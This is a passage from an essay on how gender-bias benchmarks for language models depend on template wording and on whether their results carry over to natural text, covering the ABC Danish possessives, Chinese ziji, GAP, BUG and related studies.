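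Small additions also changed the results of existing tests. One test asks a model to choose between men and women in sentences about, for instance, who prefers a field of study. When Gao and Kreiss put the words "Gender Bias Test:" in front, the bias score on one version of the test fell from 0.42 to −0.10 for Flan-T5-large and from 0.85 to 0.24 for Flan-T5-xl.

Gao and Kreiss do not conclude that the models recognise a test and behave better, since a model may have learned that texts about gender bias use "they" more often. Some of their comparisons also change more than the framing. In the multiple-choice prompts printed in the paper, the ordinary version offers "she" as an option and the version that mentions pronouns offers "they" instead. If all the prompts in that task used these options, the options alone would push answers towards "they".

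*Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (Kumar, Flint and colleagues, 2026) keeps the test sentence the same and changes only the text before it. The researchers blanked out the pronoun in WinoPron's templates and had five open models choose between the masculine and feminine forms. In one item, the technician tells the customer that BLANK could pay in cash, so the blank refers to the customer. The researchers then added a sentence before this one, in which the technician tells the customer that "she" (or "he") had finished the repair. That pronoun refers to the technician, so it doesn't indicate the customer's gender.

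Without the extra sentence, the choices of four of the five models correlated with people's ratings of how feminine each role is. With the sentence added, only Llama 3.1's correlation remained significant, and only after a masculine pronoun. The models tended to repeat the gender of the first pronoun, and for most of them that gender predicted the answer better than the stereotype did. Unrelated sentences such as "The sky is blue" generally had less effect.

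The models may have misidentified the person the blank referred to. In a separate check, they chose correctly between two people only 45% to 74% of the time. If a model links the blank to the technician, repeating "she" is reasonable. This would be a failure of coreference rather than an inconsistent gender stereotype, though it would still spoil a measurement of stereotypes.

Kumar and colleagues also report that in 19% to 52% of template pairs, depending on the model, the effect of context went beyond any fixed tendency to repeat a pronoun. They infer that correcting for context after the fact may be impossible in such cases. But this percentage depends on the prompt. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, it was above 25% when the masculine option came first and 3% when the feminine option did. The study has no human baseline, and people might also find two nearly identical sentences in a row confusing.

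Running ABC on a large language model requires an instruction, and the wording of that instruction can also affect the score. Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2024), in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, found that even the ranking of models by social bias changed with the prompt.

### More templates and a reported spread

Researchers can still use templates. If a model gives different answers for "man" and "woman" in active sentences, it does treat those sentences differently, whatever it does with passive ones. But the rewording experiments give reason to doubt general claims about a model that rest on one template. Kumar and colleagues write that they are "arguing for more robust evaluation, not an abandonment of it". Seshadri and colleagues ask for larger and more varied sets of templates, Selvam and colleagues for measures of uncertainty, and Gao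 and Kreiss for a reported range of results across prompts.

A test set with varied wording can show that a bias is robust. *SPAGBias* (2026), a test of how language models associate places with gender, found that the models were sensitive to the wording of the prompt, but every model still showed significant bias when answers from five wordings were pooled. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) tried four rewordings of a test of geographic bias on GPT-6 Luna. The model rated people's intelligence lower in places with higher infant mortality under nearly every wording, except that the correlation was almost zero when a reversed scale was used with place names. Rewording mainly changed how often the model refused to answer, in one case from 10% to 61%. So a newer model can have a fairly stable bias and an unstable refusal rate, and a single score would not distinguish them.

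Adding templates to ABC would increase the effective number of items much more than adding occupations. If *ρ* is 0.1, doubling the occupations to 120 would raise the effective number of anti-reflexive items only from 366 to 373, while doubling the templates to 76 would raise it to 733. The new templates would have to differ in structure, because 38 more sentences of the same type would shrink the error bars without showing whether the result holds for other sentences. They would also have to preserve the labels. Moving "from the desk" to the front of the Danish premise keeps the label the same, but putting the possessive inside an infinitive clause could change it by allowing *hans* to refer to the engineer.

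Researchers could report the existing data better by publishing the difference in errors between *hans* and *hendes* for each template and counting how many templates lean each way. If there were no real tendency and the templates were independent, 30 or more of the 38 would lean the same way only about once in 2,000 tests, while a split at least as uneven as 22 to 16 would occur about 40% of the time. For models that need fine-tuning, the count should cover several training runs.

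## Whether results carry over to natural text

New templates can show whether a result survives rewording, but they are still sentences that researchers wrote to test a model. Natural text consists of sentences that people wrote or spoke for other reasons. On ABC's templates, the Danish model wrongly answered "entailment" at least 86% of the time, unless it had the rule backwards. Someone who applies that result to natural text could be making any of three claims:

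| Claim | Meaning for ABC | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | The model also makes this error on some natural sentences | A few clear cases |
| Rate | The error is about as common on natural sentences of this kind as on the templates | A random sample of such sentences |
| Order | A model that beats another on ABC also beats it on natural sentences | Several models tested on both |

Templates can rank models correctly and still overstate how often they err on natural text. Suppose one model errs on 90% of the templates and 9% of comparable natural sentences, and another errs on 80% and 8%. The second model does better on both, but the error rates on the templates are ten times those on the natural sentences.

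### Why ordinary accuracy hardly registers the error

A hypothetical system checks claims against Danish source texts. It labels most pairs with 85% accuracy, but mislabels 90% of those whose label depends on *hans* or *hendes*. The table shows its overall accuracy with and without those errors. All the numbers are invented.

| Pairs that depend on the possessive | Accuracy with 90% errors on them | Accuracy with no errors on them |
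|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 77.50% | 86.50% |
| 1 in 100 | 84.25% | 85.15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 84.93% | 85.02% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 84.99% | 85.00% |

The difference is the share of such pairs multiplied by 0.9. If they make up one pair in 1,000, it is 0.09 percentage points, which is too small to detect in a test of 5,000 random pairs, where the standard error is about 0.5 points. Such a test would also contain only about five of the relevant pairs. Estimating the error rate on them to within five points either way requires about 140, and finding that many by random sampling would mean labelling about 140,000 pairs.

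Counting *hans* and *hendes* in a corpus would overstate how often the problem arises, because a possessive in the premise matters only if the hypothesis depends on who owns something.

### The defence that frequency does not matter

This rarity is also the usual reason for building a challenge set. González and colleagues call ABC a diagnostic and explain that they wanted to highlight a linguistic phenomenon, not to compare many models. On this view, the set provides counterexamples. Thousands of false entailments would refute the claim that a model understands Danish possessives, even if people rarely write such sentences.

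A rare error can also be serious. If a medical note records that a patient took *hans* pills, meaning his brother's, a checker that accepts "the patient took the patient's pills" has missed that he took someone else's medication.

The defence is sound if the labels are correct, but those of the Chinese items probably are not. Even with correct labels, the templates differ slightly from natural text. ABC's sentences are correct Danish that somebody might write, but in real text an earlier sentence has usually mentioned the man *hans* refers to, and a model might make fewer errors with that context.

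A model might also make more errors on natural text. In *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024) introduced a person with a pronoun, then had language models choose the pronoun for that person in a later sentence. Adding one sentence about somebody else, with a different pronoun, lowered accuracy by 34 points on average, while people made almost no mistakes. Predicting pronouns in English templates is quite different from NLI, but the result shows that mentioning a second person can cause errors.

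None of this supports a rate or an order, because either would require results on both kinds of text. González and colleagues did not report results for natural sentences with the same possessives. The closest dataset in their paper is XNLI, but it covers every kind of inference and, like BBNLI, uses specially written hypotheses. The comparisons below come from other tasks.

### Chinese *ziji* in constructed and corpus sentences

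The closest comparison in grammar concerns the Chinese reflexive *ziji* ("self"). For *Language Models at the Syntax-Semantics Interface*, Xiulin Yang tested 21 models on 240 constructed sentences and 320 from a Chinese corpus called BCC. Five kinds of sentence with a definite answer appear in both sets. The model had to prefer one of two versions, so guessing would score 50%. These are the averages over all the models:

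| What decides the answer | Example, with the referent | Constructed | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first-person subject | She knows that I trust *ziji* (me) | 41.3% | 65.5% |
| A subject that is not alive | She knows that the letter exposes *ziji* (her) | 87.5% | 89.4% |
| A verb for something people do to themselves | She knows that he is reflecting on *ziji* (him) | 40.2% | 65.0% |
| A verb for something people do to others | He knows that she is escaping *ziji* (him) | 70.5% | 74.8% |
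| The rule that *ziji* refers to a subject | She gave him *ziji*'s book (hers) | 50.5% | 69.6% |

Native speakers averaged 95.5% on the constructed sentences and 99.0% on the natural ones. The models' errors also occur in natural text, but at a different rate. The difference was extreme for the largest GPT-2 model. It scored 0% on constructed sentences with verbs for things people do to others, because it always chose the nearer person, but 82.5% on the natural ones.

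The order of the models changed too:

| Model | Constructed | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.5% | 99.0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 57.0% | 87.5% |
| mT5-large | 40.0% | 84.0% |
| Mengzi-BERT-base | 71.5% | 77.5% |
| GPT-2, largest version | 70.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-2, distilled version | 71.0% | 63.0% |

Over all 21 models, the rank correlation between the two averages is only about 0.09, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. With so few models, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly −0.4 to 0.5, but it excludes the strong correlation one would want before using constructed sentences to choose a model.

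However, the constructed and corpus sentences differ in more than their source. Yang put each constructed sentence into a frame such as "If Jack knew that Mary trusted *ziji*, then Mary trusted herself", and compared it with a version ending "then Mary trusted him". This is quite like an NLI item. The corpus sentences were too long for that frame, so Yang replaced *ziji* in them with an explicit form such as "herself" or "himself". The replacement format may be easier. Yang also chose the corpus sentences by hand to match the constructed ones, and changed a few to balance the genders.

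Another possible cause is that the models had seen the corpus sentences in training. Yang suspects this of GPT-4o, since most of the sentences come from literature. If so, its 99% score is a poor guide to how it would perform on new text. But several models trained on Wikipedia and other non-literary text also improved, so Yang thinks the more likely cause is that natural sentences resemble the models' training data in general.

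The study therefore gives good reason to distrust a rate measured on constructed sentences, though it cannot show how much of the change came from the text itself. It also tests which sentence a model assigns a higher probability, and it has no items in which *tā de* wrongly refers to the subject.

### GAP and BUG

Two English datasets take sentences with gendered pronouns from existing text. They test coreference and translation, so their grammar is less similar to ABC's than the *ziji* study's is, but they do measure gender bias.

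For *Mind the GAP*, Webster, Recasens and colleagues (2018) collected 4,454 Wikipedia passages that contain two names and an ambiguous pronoun. Human raters decided which name, if either, the pronoun refers to. Each passage yields two pronoun–name pairs, 8,908 in total. The collection excludes reflexives.

The passages are natural, but Webster and colleagues balanced the genders after the first search found nine masculine pronouns for every feminine one. Balancing makes the comparison between genders fairer but changes the overall error rate. A system that erred on 30% of masculine pronouns and 50% of feminine ones would have an error rate of 40% on the balanced set and 32% in the original mix.

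All four coreference systems they tested did worse on feminine pronouns in GAP. They also ran the systems on pronouns that refer to names in OntoNotes, a general collection of annotated text. The scores are F1, and the ratio divides the feminine score by the masculine one, so that 1 means equal treatment:

| System | GAP score | GAP ratio | OntoNotes score | OntoNotes ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
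| Rule-based system, 2013 | 50.5 | 0.82 | 49.2 | 1.12 |
| Neural system, 2015 | 55.0 | 0.88 | 64.2 | 0.99 |
| Neural system, 2016 | 64.2 | 0.88 | 60.6 | 0.94 |
| Neural system, 2017 | 64.7 | 0.92 | 63.4 | 0.75 |

The 2017 system has the smallest gender gap on GAP and the largest on OntoNotes. Both datasets are natural text, so a result from one may not carry over to another, let alone a result from templates. Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, because the feminine pairs in OntoNotes come from only 104 groups of coreferent expressions, and errors within a group are probably not independent.

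BUG, a dataset introduced in *Collecting a Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation* (2021), is a more direct counterpart to the templated tests. Levy, Lazar and Stanovsky derived 14 grammatical patterns from the sentences in Winogender and WinoBias and searched Wikipedia and medical research papers for matches. They found 108,419 sentences in which a pattern links an occupation to a gendered pronoun. About three quarters of the pronouns are masculine, and sentences that fit the stereotype for the occupation outnumber those that contradict it by nearly two to one.

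Three models translated the sentences into eight languages that mark gender. In every combination of model and language, gender accuracy was 12.4 to 24.3 points higher when the sentence fit the stereotype, and 14.8 to 55.2 points higher on masculine sentences than on feminine ones. The coreference model showed gaps in the same directions. For these tasks, the bias that researchers had found with templates also occurs in natural sentences.

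The size of the gaps is less certain. People who checked a sample of 1,700 sentences judged 85% to be correctly labelled. Most of the mistakes that Levy and colleagues examined were like "A physician who respects her autonomy", where the pattern links "her" to the physician although it refers to the patient. A translation that makes this physician masculine would count as a biased error, so such mistakes could inflate the measured gaps, though the paper's figures do not show by how much.

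BUG also contains difficulties that short templates leave out. Its sentences average 30.6 words, against 14.3 in the combined Winogender and WinoBias set, and 35% have more than one pronoun. The translation models relied more on stereotypes when a sentence had more pronouns. Templates can therefore understate a problem as well as exaggerate it, though the *ziji* results alone might suggest that natural text is always easier.

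### When the order of models changes

Porada and Cheung (2024), in *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*, tested the claim about order directly. They call it the challenge set assumption. If *U* is a system's score, *C* the challenge set and *D* another dataset for the same task, then for any two systems *θ* and *φ*:

*U*(*θ*, *C*) > *U*(*φ*, *C*) implies *U*(*θ*, *D*) > *U*(*φ*, *D*)

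They converted 11 English pronoun datasets to one format, in which a system chooses between two possible referents. Six contain natural text and five contain sentences in the style of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as "Jim comforted Kevin because he was so upset". Using the same format for both removes one of the main doubts about the *ziji* study.

The assumption mostly held when they compared language models with an older rule-based system, which was worse on both kinds of text. It failed when they compared Llama 3.1 70B, given 32 examples in its prompt, with Maverick, a specialised system trained on OntoNotes:

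| Dataset | Kind of text | Llama 3.1 70B | Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoGUM | Natural, several genres | 84% | 90% |
| PreCo | Natural, from English exams | 88% | 94% |
| Original Winograd sentences | Constructed | 82% | 71% |

Maverick generally did better than Llama on natural text, and Llama did better on constructed text. The one exception was a challenge set on which Maverick did better, but this is consistent with the pattern because the set was made by altering real forum posts. The contrast was even greater when Porada and Cheung trained a smaller Llama model on constructed sentences. Systems seem to do best on the kind of text they learned from.

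If ABC is used to compare a fine-tuned NLI model with a prompted language model, the ranking may therefore not hold on natural text, since the two learn from very different material. The ranking of two versions of the same model might carry over more reliably. But the evidence comes from English coreference and may not apply to Danish possessives, which require a grammatical rule rather than the world knowledge needed for Winograd sentences.

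In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) asked whether short, contrived tests of gender bias, which they call "trick tests", predict bias in realistic use. In one trick test, they asked a model to resolve the pronouns in WinoBias sentences. In the others, they checked whether it continued phrases such as "accountant is" with masculine or feminine words. To test realistic use, they had the models write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users and exercises for learners of English, each about a person in one of 40 occupations. They counted the pronouns to determine the person's gender.

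The models were three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM. Among the Llama models, the middle size was the least biased on all three trick measures:

| Measure | Trick test | Realistic tasks in which the middle size was also least biased |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from an equal split between men and women | Continuing a phrase | English exercises |
| Lean towards men | Continuing a phrase | Bedtime stories |
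| Agreement with stereotypes | WinoBias | None |

Each of the three measures covers three realistic tasks, and choosing a model by its trick test results gave the right model in two of these nine cases. Choosing one of the three models at random would have given the right one in three cases on average. Lum and colleagues report a similar pattern for Flan-PaLM, and they found that results on the realistic tasks were largely uncorrelated with each other.

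With only three or four models in a family, a moderate relationship could easily go unnoticed. The realistic tasks also measure something different from ABC, because each ABC item has a correct answer, while a story about an engineer can have a male or female main character and bias appears only in the pattern over many stories. Still, the study's results make it hard to justify choosing a model for one use because it showed little bias in a test built for another.

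Rankings of systems can change even when the test sentences stay the same. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) asked seven systems the same questions through the programming interface that researchers normally use and through the chat website that the public uses. One of the nine benchmarks was BBQ, a question-answering test for social bias, and they used 200 of its items. Average accuracy on these was 93.3% through the programming interface and 91.1% on the website.

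Six of the seven systems kept the same order on BBQ. GPT 5.3 Instant moved from sixth place to first because its score rose from 91.5% to 93.9% while the others' fell. The scores were close together, so a small change was enough to alter the ranking. Over all nine benchmarks, the average rank correlation was 0.52. It was 0.11 on a knowledge test where every system scored between about 92% and 96%, and 0.96 on one where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%.

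The researchers could not confirm that both routes led to the same version of each model, and the study provides no evidence about natural text because it used only benchmark questions. It is relevant to scores that are close together, like ABC's four published scores, which lie between 0.330 and 0.380. If several models scored that close together on the Danish items, even a smaller change than the one from templates to real passages would probably change their order.

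### How selection alone can change a finding

Natural items can also mislead if researchers select them for difficulty, as illustrated by two studies of human agreement on NLI labels. Both concern words that affect which way an inference runs. For example, "A dog is barking" entails "An animal is barking", but "No dog is barking" does not entail "No animal is barking". Choi (2026) found in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* that people disagreed more about the label when the hypothesis contained such a word.

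The items came from ChaosNLI, which has 100 human labels per item. Its SNLI and MultiNLI portions include only items on which exactly three of the original five labels agreed. Choi (2026), in *Selection Shapes the Boundary*, then repeated the analysis on the full SNLI and MultiNLI development sets.

Both studies used Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a random item from one group scores higher than a random item from the other, minus the probability of the reverse. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative value here means less agreement on hypotheses with such words.

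| Items | Cliff's delta |
|---|---|
| ChaosNLI, selected for disagreement | −0.284 |
| SNLI, full development set | +0.032 |
| MultiNLI, matched | +0.045 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | +0.059 |

The sign changed, but Choi does not call this a reversal. All the new values are below 0.10, the smallest effect Choi had decided in advance to treat as meaningful, and the SNLI value is not statistically significant. The two studies also measured agreement on different scales, so the effect sizes are not directly comparable. The safest reading is that a moderate effect in the selected items practically disappeared in the full datasets.

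In matched MultiNLI, words of this kind occur in 35.0% of the hypotheses on which all five labels agreed and 30.8% of those with a three-to-two or similar split. This difference can't be observed in ChaosNLI because it leaves out the unanimous items.

The example concerns agreement among people, not errors by models. But challenge sets involve much stronger selection than ChaosNLI. For instance, the correlation between ABC's gender gaps and the share of women in each occupation might be quite different in sentences not chosen for their possessives.

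### A study that would settle the matter

A direct test would start with real Danish passages. Researchers would search newspapers, web forums and transcribed conversation for clauses with a person as subject and a possessive in the object. They would randomly sample those with *sin*, *hans* and *hendes*, and keep the two sentences before each. They should record how many sentences they searched so they can later undo any balancing between the three words.

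About 400 passages with each possessive would be enough to estimate the error rate for *hans* or *hendes* to within five percentage points, if the passages come from different texts. The margin for the difference between the two rates would be up to seven points, so detecting gaps as small as those in ABC would require a larger sample.

Natural text does not come with hypotheses, so one must be written for each passage. The simplest way is to use the same pattern for all of them, as ABC does, stating that the thing belongs to the subject. To learn how often the problem arises in practice, the researchers would need to take a second, random sample of claims from real machine-written summaries and count those whose label depends on a possessive. If one claim in 1,000 did and the model got half of these wrong, possessives would cause one error per 2,000 claims.

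Each passage would then appear in three versions with the same hypothesis:

| Version | Text | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | The original sentence and the two before it | |
| Sentence | The original sentence alone | No context |
| Template | An ABC-style sentence with the same possessive, verb and object, and an occupation as subject | Shorter, with standard wording |

If the model made many more errors on the sentence alone than on the passage, context had been helping it. If errors increased only with the template, the artificial wording would be the likely cause. The *ziji* study could not distinguish between these explanations because its two sets had different sentences and formats.

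Several readers should judge ownership and choose an NLI label for each version separately, since they may be able to tell only from context that *hans* refers to the subject. The clearest evidence of whether the problem occurs, and how often, would be model errors on passages where nearly all readers agree that the owner is someone else. Passages on which readers disagree should stay in the dataset, and the models should be compared with the readers' answers.

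Swapping *hans* for *hendes* works in the template but often fails in the natural passage. If the text has just mentioned a man called Peter, *hendes* has nobody to refer to. The researchers would have to change Peter to a woman as well, or make the swap only in passages that don't otherwise reveal the owner's gender. Similarly, Gautam and colleagues chose templates over natural collections such as BUG because real sentences are often tied to one occupation or become ungrammatical with another pronoun. Templates are therefore better for isolating the effect of gender, though natural passages are better for measuring the error rate.

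For the claim about order, the number of models matters more than the number of sentences. If the true correlation between template and passage scores is 0.8, a typical 95% interval would run from about 0.1 to 0.97 with seven models, which is almost useless, and from about 0.55 to 0.92 with 20. The 20 should include XLM-100, for comparison with the 2020 results, as well as newer fine-tuned models and prompted language models, because Porada and Cheung found that the order changed between systems that had learned in different ways. As Choi did, the researchers should decide before seeing the results how strong a correlation would justify using the templates to choose between models.
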